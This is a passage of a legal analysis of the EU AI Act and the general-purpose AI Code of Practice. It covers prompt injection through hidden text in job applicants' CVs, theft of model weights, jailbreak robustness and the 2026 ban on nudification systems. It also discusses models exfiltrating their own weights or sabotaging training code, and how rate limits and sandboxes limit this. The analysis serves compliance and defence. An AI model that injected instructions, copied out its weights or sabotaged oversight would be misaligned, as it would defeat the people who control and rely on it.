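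The applicant is clearly a third party, since she neither supplies nor operates the tool. It is less obvious that she is "unauthorised", because the employer invited her to submit a CV. The better view is that this invitation does not include permission to give the tool instructions. Otherwise paragraph 5 would not cover many of the attacks it lists, because attackers often submit adversarial examples through a channel they are allowed to use.

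The other conditions are easier. The applicant altered an output by exploiting the model's failure to reliably distinguish the employer's instructions from the text it is supposed to assess. This weakness is specific to AI, because fixed rules that count years of experience would ignore her sentence. If she had instead listed, in white letters, 40 skills she does not have, she could have fooled a simple keyword search as well, so the vulnerability would have been an ordinary one. If she had claimed a false degree in black letters, she would not have exploited any vulnerability, because the recruiter would have believed it too.

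Paragraph 5 does not name prompt injection, but its list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A model that obeys injected text makes a mistake because the tool's intended purpose is to rank applicants on their merits, though the provider might argue that the model correctly followed the instructions in the text.

Paragraph 5 alone should govern the attack, although paragraph 4 could be read to cover it too. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons", and it does not say that the errors must be accidental. On that reading, the provider would owe the applicant's rivals a tool "as resilient as possible", and organisational measures too. But every successful attack produces some error, so paragraph 4 would then cover all of them and the separate standard in paragraph 5 would have no purpose. Paragraph 4 could still apply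 to the underlying weakness, because ordinary text can trigger it too.

Paragraph 5 does not require a perfect defence here. The attack threatens other applicants' fair access to a job, which is serious but not a danger to life. But it takes the applicant almost no effort and her motive is obvious, so the provider should have foreseen it. The provider could have the tool read only what is visible on the page, which would stop instructions hidden in white text but not one written in black text among the applicant's hobbies. It could also flag CVs that contain sentences addressed to a machine, and show the recruiter the reasons for each score. A provider that did none of this would probably be in breach on either reading of the standard, while one that did all of it probably would not be, even if an ingenious new phrasing still got through.

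A recruiter on the employer's own staff might add the white line to a friend's CV before uploading it. The provider could argue that she acts for the deployer and so is not a third party. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes people who are authorised to process the data under the controller's direct authority. The recruiter is authorised to upload CVs but not to tamper with them, so by analogy she becomes a third party when she tampers with one. This question makes little difference to the provider's design, because a filter for white text works the same way whoever typed it.

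She would have more effect by leaving the CVs alone and using her own password to change the tool's scoring instructions. This exploits no vulnerability in the usual sense, unless one person's ability to change the settings unnoticed counts as one. The best defence is to require a second person to approve every change. This is an organisational measure, and paragraph 5 requires only technical ones, although a provider could build the approval step into the software. Most of the responsibility then falls on the employer, under its duties as a deployer and under the GDPR. If the employer's management ordered the change, for example to lower the scores of applicants over 50, there would be no third party and no attack under paragraph 5, but the employer would face a claim for discrimination.

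An applicant might write her CV with a chatbot and accidentally paste in part of her own request, including the words "make this candidate sound outstanding". If the model takes this as an instruction and raises her score, paragraph 5 does not apply, because nobody tried to manipulate the system. Paragraph 4 does apply, so the provider must make the system "as resilient as possible" and take organisational measures, even though the file could be identical to an attacker's. If she had instead downloaded a template in which somebody else had planted the instruction, paragraph 5 would apply, although she knew nothing about it.

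Neither the provider nor an authority can tell from the file alone which paragraph applies to it. It makes sense to treat the weakness as a fault under paragraph 4 from the start, since it will cause accidents whether or not anyone attacks. The resulting protection will also stop careless attackers. It may not stop an attacker who opens a trial account, tries 50 phrasings and submits the one that worked. To protect against that attacker, the provider must do the further work that paragraph 5 requires.

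### Gaps that the literature finds

Article 15 regulates AI systems, which include interfaces, databases and filters as well as models, while most research on attacks tests models. Paragraph 5 lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, and Nolte and colleagues infer from this list that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. They acknowledge that components may depend on one another. In the CV example, separate tests could miss the problem, because the text extractor correctly extracts all the text and the model scores honest CVs correctly. The weakness appears only when the extractor passes hidden text to the model. A provider therefore also has to test the complete tool with manipulated CVs, and Article 9 supports this because it requires the testing of systems.

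The requirement to perform "consistently" throughout the lifecycle is also unclear. The Act does not define "lifecycle", and Article 12 uses "lifetime" instead. Nolte and colleagues consider whether lifecycle also includes design and decommissioning, and suggest the term may mean that providers should think about Article 15 from the design stage. For consistency, they point to variance, a measure of how far results scatter around their average, where low variance would indicate consistent performance.

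Variance is a better measure of consistency against accidents than against attacks, because attackers change their methods. Suppose a provider tests its CV-ranking tool every quarter against the same 500 manipulated CVs, and the tool resists 95% of them each time, so the variance is zero. Meanwhile, applicants exchange new phrasings online, and the tool's resistance to the tricks in current use falls from 95% to 60%, although nobody has changed the software. The tool is meant to rank real applicants, so the provider should update its test set as the tricks change. Low variance is not enough in any case, since a system that fails half the time every quarter also has zero variance.

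Article 15 provides no metric for resistance to attack, and its paragraph 3 requires providers to declare only levels of accuracy. But Article 13 requires the instructions to include a level of cybersecurity, and Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers must therefore choose a measure themselves, and their choice can make the system look more secure than it is. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and on altered data. If 20 of 10,000 CVs in the altered data contain hidden instructions and all 20 attacks succeed, accuracy falls by no more than 0.2 percentage points, although the attack success rate is 100%. Nolte and colleagues call for research into such "robustness hacking".

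A probabilistic threshold for attacks means little unless the provider specifies the attacker, including how many tries they get and what they know about the system. Two providers could both declare that their tools resist 95% of attacks, even if one tested a list of old attacks and the other paid specialists to attack its tool for a month. Article 13 requires "complete, correct and clear" instructions, which is a good argument for making providers explain the figure, but it does not specify how they should do so.

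Nolte and colleagues also criticise paragraph 5 for omitting organisational measures, but note that the deployer's duty to take such measures reduces the effect of the omission. Article 17 fills more of the gap by requiring providers to have a quality management system, with procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. An authority could use these rules against a provider that lets any contractor change the training data unchecked. How much Article 17 requires depends on the size of the provider's organisation, but every provider must ensure the necessary level of protection.

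### When Article 15 applies

Article 15 does not bind any provider yet. Under the original Act, high-risk systems would have come under it from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 if they belonged to regulated products. The European Union's 2026 regulation set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are products under the EU laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, for example in medical devices, lifts and toys.

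The regulation gives late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons, along with the late standards. The Commission may also limit Article 15 for products where existing product law provides equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

Article 15 will not apply directly to some products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, which have their own legislation. The Commission is to add the Act's requirements to that legislation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group, and the corresponding rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

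Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from Article 15 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the regulation's recitals, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and certain large EU databases by the end of that year.

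This exemption is poorly suited to attacks because a provider that leaves the design unchanged keeps it, even though a weakness that was obscure in 2027 may be common knowledge in 2029. Redesigning the tool to stop hidden instructions may count as a significant change and trigger all the duties for high-risk systems. A small security patch probably would not, but the regulation does not specify which security changes count.

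Until the new dates arrive, the employer in the CV example must rely on other law. The GDPR requires it to secure applicants' personal data, including against unlawful alteration. That clearly covers theft of the CVs, and arguably covers a falsified score as altered personal data. Discrimination law also applies, and the employer may have a contractual claim against the provider. Makers of medical devices already have cybersecurity duties under their own regulation. The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, except the ban on generating intimate images, which applies from 2 December 2026. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

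## 2024 to 2025: protecting the largest models from theft

Article 15 of the AI Act mainly concerns people who tamper with a high-risk system. With the largest general-purpose models, the greater danger is often that someone copies the weights and removes the safeguards. Article 55(1)(d), which has applied since August 2025, covers this danger by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

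The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also classify smaller models this way. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a system or product.

### What Recital 115 adds

Recital 115 adds detail missing from Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, providers should "duly consider" accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. They can address these risks by securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through security policies and digital and physical access controls.

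Accidental leakage seems out of place in a list that the recital introduces as a matter of "malicious use or attacks". It is probably included because a leak has the same consequences as a theft. If an engineer mistakenly copies the weights to a public folder, anyone who finds them can retrain the model for harmful purposes. Unlike Article 15, Recital 115 therefore sets the same standard whether an employee's mistake or a hacker made the weights public.

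The recital also mentions security policies and operational security, which go beyond the technical solutions of Article 15(5). A model provider that lets a single contractor download the weights would therefore struggle to argue that the law doesn't cover its staff rules.

The Code of Practice has a separate commitment on jailbreaks ("circumvention of safety measures" in the recital). Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" also includes the attacks listed in Article 15, such as data poisoning.

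### Security without robustness

Nolte and colleagues found no counterpart to Article 15(4) for general-purpose models. Neither Article 55 nor its recital deals with unintentional causes of inconsistent performance, so the Act does not expressly require these models to cope with noisy data or with inputs that differ from their training data. They cite research showing that such problems affect general-purpose models too. They suggest that the omission may stem from difficult negotiations, since the Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover these models.

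Article 15(4) still covers the model's errors when the model is part of a high-risk system, and signatories of the Code must consider "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk. The remaining gap is mostly the ordinary errors of general chatbots and writing assistants, which are too minor to be systemic and occur outside high-risk uses.

### Whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate"

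High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while the largest models need an "adequate" one. Nolte and colleagues set out a case for treating these as different standards. The Cambridge Dictionary defines "adequate" as enough for a purpose and "appropriate" as right for a particular situation, so an adequate level would be a minimum and an appropriate level could be higher. A lower standard for the largest models would make some sense, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its maker struggles to identify every risk, whereas a high-risk system has a defined purpose.

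They also give two arguments for treating the words as synonyms. Recital 115 uses both in one sentence, calling for "adequate technical and established solutions" that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". Many other language versions of the Act use the same word in both articles: *approprié* in French, *adecuado* in Spanish, *angemessen* in German and *adeguato* in Italian.

A court would probably treat the two words as equivalent, although Nolte and colleagues leave the question to future technical standards. The language versions are better evidence of equivalence than the sentence in Recital 115, because all of them are equally authentic and EU courts compare them when one is ambiguous. A drafter who uses two words in one sentence, as in the recital, may want two meanings. A lower standard would also be odd, because the models that can do the most damage would need less protection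 than a tool that ranks job applicants.

### The Security Goal

The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, describes the duty in more detail. Its chapter on the largest models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), contains ten commitments. In Commitment 6, signatories promise enough security to keep the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a provider complies with the Act.

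Under Measure 6.1, each signatory must define a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and it must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so no signatory may leave outside criminals or insiders out of its goal.

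The glossary defines non-state external threats by their resources. They are hostile operations by non-state actors who:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- spend several months on the operation, with a total budget of up to EUR 1 million for it;
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

This is far more specific than anything in Article 15, where "resilient" leaves open how strong an attacker the system must withstand. A signatory's security team can plan against ten professionals with a known budget. It could even hire ten such people for several months to try to steal the weights. If they succeeded, the signatory would have missed its goal. Their failure would be encouraging but not conclusive, because another team might find a different way in.

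The definition does not specify whether the budget covers the attackers' pay. If it does, paying ten people EUR 20,000 a month each for five months would use up the whole million, leaving nothing for bribes or for buying undisclosed software flaws. If it does not, the attacker is considerably stronger. The definition also does not mention the attackers' tools. One person who uses AI to do the work of ten professionals should count as "roughly comparable" to them, so the number of criminals who fit the definition will grow as AI systems get better at hacking.

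A million euros is also little compared with the value of the target. A rival company could save a great deal of money by spending EUR 5 million to steal a model that cost EUR 200 million to train. That spending would exceed the glossary's budget, so the signatory must include such a rival in the Security Goal only if it is an "expected" threat actor.

### RAND's levels and the earlier draft

The definition closely follows *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND describes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers of the third class, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND describes that class as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure and no prior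 access. The Code uses almost the same figures, but in a different currency.

RAND describes two stronger classes of attacker. An attacker in the fourth class has about 100 people, a year and $10 million, along with state resources such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications. An attacker in the fifth has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, which is a thousand times the budget in the Code's definition.

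The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, required signatories to reach at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and to work towards higher levels such as SL4 and SL5. The final version drops these levels. Signatories must still protect against at least the kind of attacker described in SL3, but the Code no longer explicitly requires them to work towards stronger protection. They must also explain to the Commission's AI Office how far their measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance, and RAND's report appears only as an example of such guidance.

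The change gives signatories more freedom, though less than it first appears, because the minimum is nearly the same. A signatory can meet the goal without following RAND's list of measures. But the draft would have let the AI Office simply ask a company whose models had become much more dangerous when it would reach SL4. Under the final text, the AI Office would have to argue that the company should expect stronger attackers.

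### Attacks by states

Neither Measure 6.1 nor the glossary mentions states as attackers. This is the most important omission, because states have the greatest means to steal the largest models and may well want them more than anyone else does. The provider decides whether a state is among the "other expected threat actors".

There are good reasons not to require every signatory to withstand every state. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or force a supplier to cooperate. A company can make this harder but can hardly prevent it alone. RAND concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. If the Code had required such protection immediately, signatories would have had to stop developing their best models or sign a promise they could not keep.

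However, it makes sense to read "expected" as referring to the attackers a careful provider would foresee, rather than whichever ones the provider chooses to expect. A company that trains one of the world's most capable models could hardly claim that no foreign government is interested in it, though smaller signatories with less capable models could do so more credibly.

Commitment 6 also limits the provider's choice by requiring that the risks from theft be acceptable under the signatory's own criteria, whoever the thief is. If a company finds that a state could easily steal its model, and that the model would help whoever stole it to build biological weapons, a Security Goal that covers only criminals does not make that risk acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, the company then may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for calling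 the risk acceptable. The weakness of this arrangement is that the same company sets the criteria, estimates the risk and writes the justification.

A private hacking firm that works for a government is legally a non-state actor, but it may have a state's money and protection. Such a firm would often exceed the budget limit in the glossary's definition of non-state external threats, so the signatory would again have to decide whether to expect attacks from it.

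### Equivalent measures, and models that need no protection

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" security measures, including those in the Code's Appendix 4, which pairs each objective with one or more default measures. A signatory may replace any default with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office before releasing a model. This flexibility suits a field in which a specific technique may be obsolete within a few years. It also gives the AI Office more to assess, since judging whether two measures are equivalent takes more expertise than checking whether a signatory has adopted a listed measure.

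The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of the largest models accept as best, so a careless industry could set itself a low standard. The Code's recitals counter this by acknowledging that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This is a more demanding standard than the "generally acknowledged" state of the art that Article 8 applies to high-risk systems.

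Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, but they have to protect weights from the moment training produces them, possibly before anyone has measured what the model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers one solution in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer. In the August 2025 version, the developer must reach RAND's SL3 before it develops a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. The threshold is solving, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The developer therefore has to forecast the model's abilities and secure its servers in advance. METR adds that the example measures may not be sufficient and that the Code does not prescribe these tiers.

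Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It also spares providers the cost of guarding outdated models. But it raises several problems:

- The Code does not specify how to compare capabilities. A model may be worse than a free one at programming and better at chemistry. The safer reading is that such a model is not inferior, because a thief who wants help with chemical weapons would still gain from stealing it.
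- The downloadable model does not have to be one that its developer chose to release. If thieves publish a leading company's weights, every competitor with a weaker model could claim the exemption, at least on the wording.
- The reasoning covers theft but not sabotage. A weaker model may run inside the software of thousands of companies, and an intruder who secretly alters its weights can harm all of them, however good the free alternatives are. By contrast, a law in Illinois will require safeguards against tampering as well as theft from January 2027, according to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

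The commitment also ends for a model once its weights are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. A company can therefore end the duty by publishing the weights, but it may publish them only if it finds the resulting risks acceptable and its safeguards are robust enough for that kind of release. It is unclear whether the duty also ends when a thief publishes the weights, but the company would then have little left to protect against except tampering with its own copy.

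Article 55 contains neither of these exceptions. A provider that relies on them must in effect argue that having no special protection is "adequate" for a model that thieves have no reason to steal. That argument is strong for theft but much weaker for sabotage. Because compliance with the Code is not conclusive, the Commission could still apply Article 55 to a model that the Code exempts.

### The measures in Appendix 4

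Appendix 4 has five parts. The table summarises their objectives and the main default measures.

| Part | Objectives | Main default measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Keep intruders out of the network; reduce deception of staff, malware and exploitable software flaws | Multi-factor authentication, e-mail filtering, rules on removable media, regular updates |
| 4.2 Stored and running weights | Account for every copy; prevent unauthorised copying, access and entry to buildings | A register of all copies, alerts, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
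| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Limit the people and software that can reach the weights; make it harder to extract them | Access reviews at least every six months, security checks of interface code, limits on output rates |
| 4.4 Insider threats | Keep out and recognise hostile insiders; prevent models from copying themselves; reduce sabotage | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks of training data for tampering |
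| 4.5 Assurance | Confirm that the measures work; detect attacks and respond to them | External reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reported flaws, integrity tests of staff, monitoring software, a security team |

Parts 4.2 and 4.3 cover unreleased weights and contain the most specific demands. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that machine could then read them. Signatories must therefore decrypt weights only into temporary memory, and should use confidential computing "as appropriate". Confidential computing uses special hardware to isolate data while the processor works on it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot easily read it.

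Limits on output rates slow a thief down. If the weights take up one terabyte and an interface can send out at most one gigabyte an hour, copying them takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The attackers described in the glossary have several months, so the limit alone would not stop them. It would give the security team six weeks to notice the traffic, so it depends on the monitoring in part 4.5.

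Most of the appendix's specific measures protect only the weights, although Recital 115 also mentions algorithms and data sets. Someone who steals a company's training methods may be able to build a similar model without access to the original, though they would still have to pay for the computing power.

External checks depend on the provider's judgement. Signatories need outside reviews of their security only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", and simulated attacks only "as appropriate". A company with a large security team could therefore meet part 4.5 without an outside review. This is a poor arrangement because outsiders find it hard to observe whether a company is meeting the duty, and a company that overestimates its own security team is unlikely to call in reviewers. The AI Office receives any outside review, and it supervises the provider with or without one.

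### The model as an insider

The glossary's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. It also includes hostile operations by AI models and AI systems with access to sensitive resources, such as "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights or related assets out of secure storage.

This could happen if a company uses a model as a programming assistant inside its own network. The model can run code, and it may have access to passwords and the servers that hold its weights. If it pursued a goal its developers did not intend, it could use this access to send a copy of itself elsewhere. The Code also lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that signatories must always assess.

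The distinction between accidents and attacks does not fit self-exfiltration well. It resembles an accident in that no person may have intended it. But a model that tries to get out can look for gaps, adapt when a method fails and try again, so a low average failure rate is not very reassuring. Under Article 15(5) the model would not be a third party, since it is part of the system. Article 15(4), on faults inside the system, fits better, but its usual remedies do not help because a backup copy of the same model may attempt the same thing. The Code avoids the problem by focusing on who has access and what they could do with it. For the same reason, its definition of insider threats can include accidental leaks as well as hostile acts.

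Someone outside the company may also cause the model's behaviour. An attacker who starts without access could gain it through the model, using prompt injection to make the programming assistant send out the weights. The signatory has to cover this under either heading, and a sandbox helps whatever the cause.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in which the model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. Sandboxing is the only default measure in part 4.4 aimed specifically at self-exfiltration. Several of the others, such as background checks, make sense only for people. The closest equivalent to a background check for a model is in another part of the Code, which requires signatories to test their models for dangerous tendencies with methods that reduce the risk of the model deceiving its testers.

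The protection against sabotage is even weaker. Part 4.4 expressly covers sabotage by models, but its default measure is to check training data for tampering. A model that helps write the software for training its successor could introduce a fault into that software without changing any data. The signatory can add a further measure, such as human review of all code the model writes, but the appendix doesn't list one.

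Signatories that know or reasonably suspect that a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of that involvement. The Code expressly counts the theft of weights and self-exfiltration as such breaches. The limit is ten days if the model's involvement led to a death.

### Signatories, publication and objections

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists twenty-one companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which is relevant to few of the signatories because most do not make models with systemic risk. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the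 *AI Act* article by the French law firm UGGC Avocats.

Signatories must describe their Security Goal in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives without redactions except those that national security laws require. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may also remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. In July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This account helps explain OpenAI's approach, but it is the company's own assessment.

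Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of defences helps a thief. But disclosing which kinds of attacker a security goal covers, for example criminals but not states, would tell a thief little and would be useful to customers and other governments. The Code allows companies to publish this but does not clearly require it.

Researchers can still compare companies' public commitments with the Code's text. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for the third draft in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, collecting passages from leading companies' public documents for each security and safety measure. This helps show what the industry already accepts as best practice, but it cannot establish whether a company does what it has promised.

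The Code is voluntary, which UGGC Avocats considers regrettable "in a way", but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed. The law firm notes that the Commission has announced stricter controls for providers that have not. But a company that has not signed has not accepted that it must, at a minimum, resist an attacker with ten professionals and a million euros. It could argue that "adequate" protection means protection against a weaker attacker, and the Commission would have to show why that is wrong.

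The Commission would probably start from the Code even then. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence norms elsewhere. A company that did not sign would find it hard to explain why its weights need less protection than Google's or OpenAI's if they are equally dangerous.

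## 2025 to 2026: safeguards that must withstand misuse

Someone who wants harmful output from a model can usually open an account and ask for it, whereas stealing the model's weights requires breaking into the company's network. Two European texts address misuse by users. Commitment 5 of the Code of Practice covers the largest general-purpose models. A new ban covers AI systems of any size that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

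### Why Article 15 misses the lawful user

Article 15(5) protects high-risk systems against "unauthorised third parties". A paying customer is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party, because she has a contract with the provider and the system is running for her. By contrast, a job applicant who hides instructions in her CV is an outsider who changes a result the employer relies on. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot changes only the answer to her own request, and the person she harms may never have used the system.

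A court could read "unauthorised third party" to include a user who jailbreaks a system. Terms of use normally forbid jailbreaks, so she exceeds her permission, much as a recruiter does when she tampers with a CV. This is a fair reading of "unauthorised", but it strains "third party", because any customer who broke the terms of use would become one. The question seldom matters in practice, since general chatbots and image generators are usually not high-risk systems. Even for those that are, Article 9 requires measures only against the risks of intended use.

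The Act's duties for deployers also do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Article 2(10)). A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude picture of a classmate may commit a crime under national law, but he does not breach the AI Act. The Act can therefore prevent such pictures only through its duties for providers.

For the largest models, Recital 115 treats jailbreaks as a cybersecurity risk. The chapter on these models in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, separates jailbreaks from security. Commitment 6, on security, cites Recital 115 as part of its legal basis, while Commitment 5, on safeguards, cites only Article 55(1) and Recital 114. As a result, the Security Goal covers theft but not jailbreaking by customers.

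### How robust is "sufficiently robust"?

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, and attackers can use it to remove the model's safeguards. "Robust" here means resistant to attack, whereas Article 15 uses the word in a narrower sense that concerns accidents.

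The measure does not specify a success rate or a type of attacker. Safeguards are sufficient if they keep the systemic risks acceptable, and the signatory itself defines "acceptable" under Measure 4.1. The procedure has four steps:

1. The signatory identifies its model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
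2. For each of these four, it defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. It describes the safeguards that each tier calls for, and justifies why they keep the risk acceptable.
4. It assesses the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

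Suppose a provider expects 500 people a year to try to get its model to help with a major cyberattack, and will accept no more than five successes. Its safeguards must stop 99% of these people. A competitor with an equally capable model and the same number of expected attempts accepts 50 successes, so it needs to stop only 90%. Both companies have applied Measure 5.1 correctly, although one lets through ten times as many attackers. Signatories may also describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of using figures, which makes their standards harder to compare.

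The safety margin must allow for uncertainty about the safeguards, including the possibility that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. If the first provider's safeguards stopped exactly 99% of attacks in testing, it would have no margin, and a new jailbreak that tripled the attacks' success rate would let 15 people through. To allow for that, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.7% in testing. The margin is a sensible way to allow for attacks that the testers didn't try, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate", so a signatory could choose a very small one.

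The signatory must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also compare the model's risks with the safeguards in place against its risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. This comparison shows how much depends on the safeguards. If two companies accepted risks that differed tenfold for similar models, an official would have good grounds to ask the more lenient company for an explanation. The company would have a reason to answer well, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

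### Testers who match the attacker

Article 55(1)(a) requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not, to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools in order to identify and reduce systemic risks. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

The testing requirement obliges providers to look for weaknesses but sets no standard that their safeguards must meet. If testers broke every safeguard in an afternoon and wrote a careful report, the provider would have met the requirement. Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, would then oblige it to act on the report. Neither provision specifies how skilled the testers must be or how strong the safeguards must become, but the Code addresses both.

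Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves a criminal group whose programmers can retrain a model, the signatory's testers must retrain the model too. If they only counted how often the model refused dangerous questions, they would be testing against a weaker attacker than the one in the scenario.

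This rule has a weakness, because the signatory writes the scenario. If the scenario includes only a lone amateur, the testers have to match only an amateur. The Code sets no minimum level of attacker here, although it sets one for thieves. Two other provisions limit the problem. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, whichever attacker the scenario assumes. The Code also lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as a possible source of risk, so a signatory that ignored capable attackers would have to explain why.

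Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards, including under attack. The more they rely on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. A weapons filter needs little testing if the model could not help to build a weapon anyway, but it needs extensive testing if the model could help and only the filter makes the risk acceptable.

Signatories to the Code must consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective. If someone publishes a working jailbreak every 60 days and the provider takes ten days to block each one, anyone who follows the news can get round the safeguard for a sixth of the year, even if it stopped 99% of attacks on the day of release. A signatory that reports only the release-day figure has not done what the appendix requires. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate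 for most evaluations, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use.

### The 2026 ban

In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created sexualised images of women and children without permission. After the outcry, the Commission considered adding a ban to the AI Act, as Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*, reported that month. The ban became law in July as part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It added two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices:

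- Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent.
- Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it, unless national law provides a defence.

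Both points prohibit selling, supplying and using such systems, but a new paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider is in breach if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. For any other system, it is in breach only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
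- Users can obtain it "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

A deployer is in breach only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. Under paragraph 1b, an edit that does not expose more of the person or change the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing picture, does not count as manipulation.

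The ban applies to every provider, including a student who publishes an app, and the Act's open-source exemption does not cover Article 5. The ban does not require a third party or a technical vulnerability, so the ordinary case is a customer who misuses the service.

The difference is clearest when the customer lies. Under Recital 12, a system for making nude pictures of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his former partner and ticks a box to confirm that she agrees. This would not count as an attack under Article 15(5), because he exploits no weakness in the system. The ban, however, requires the provider to expect such lies, and a tick box would hardly be a "reliable" way to demonstrate consent.

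"Reproducible" needs some care, because image generators work partly at random and the same request can fail many times before it succeeds. Suppose a reworded request gets past the safeguards in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, a user who tries 50 times gets at least one prohibited image with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

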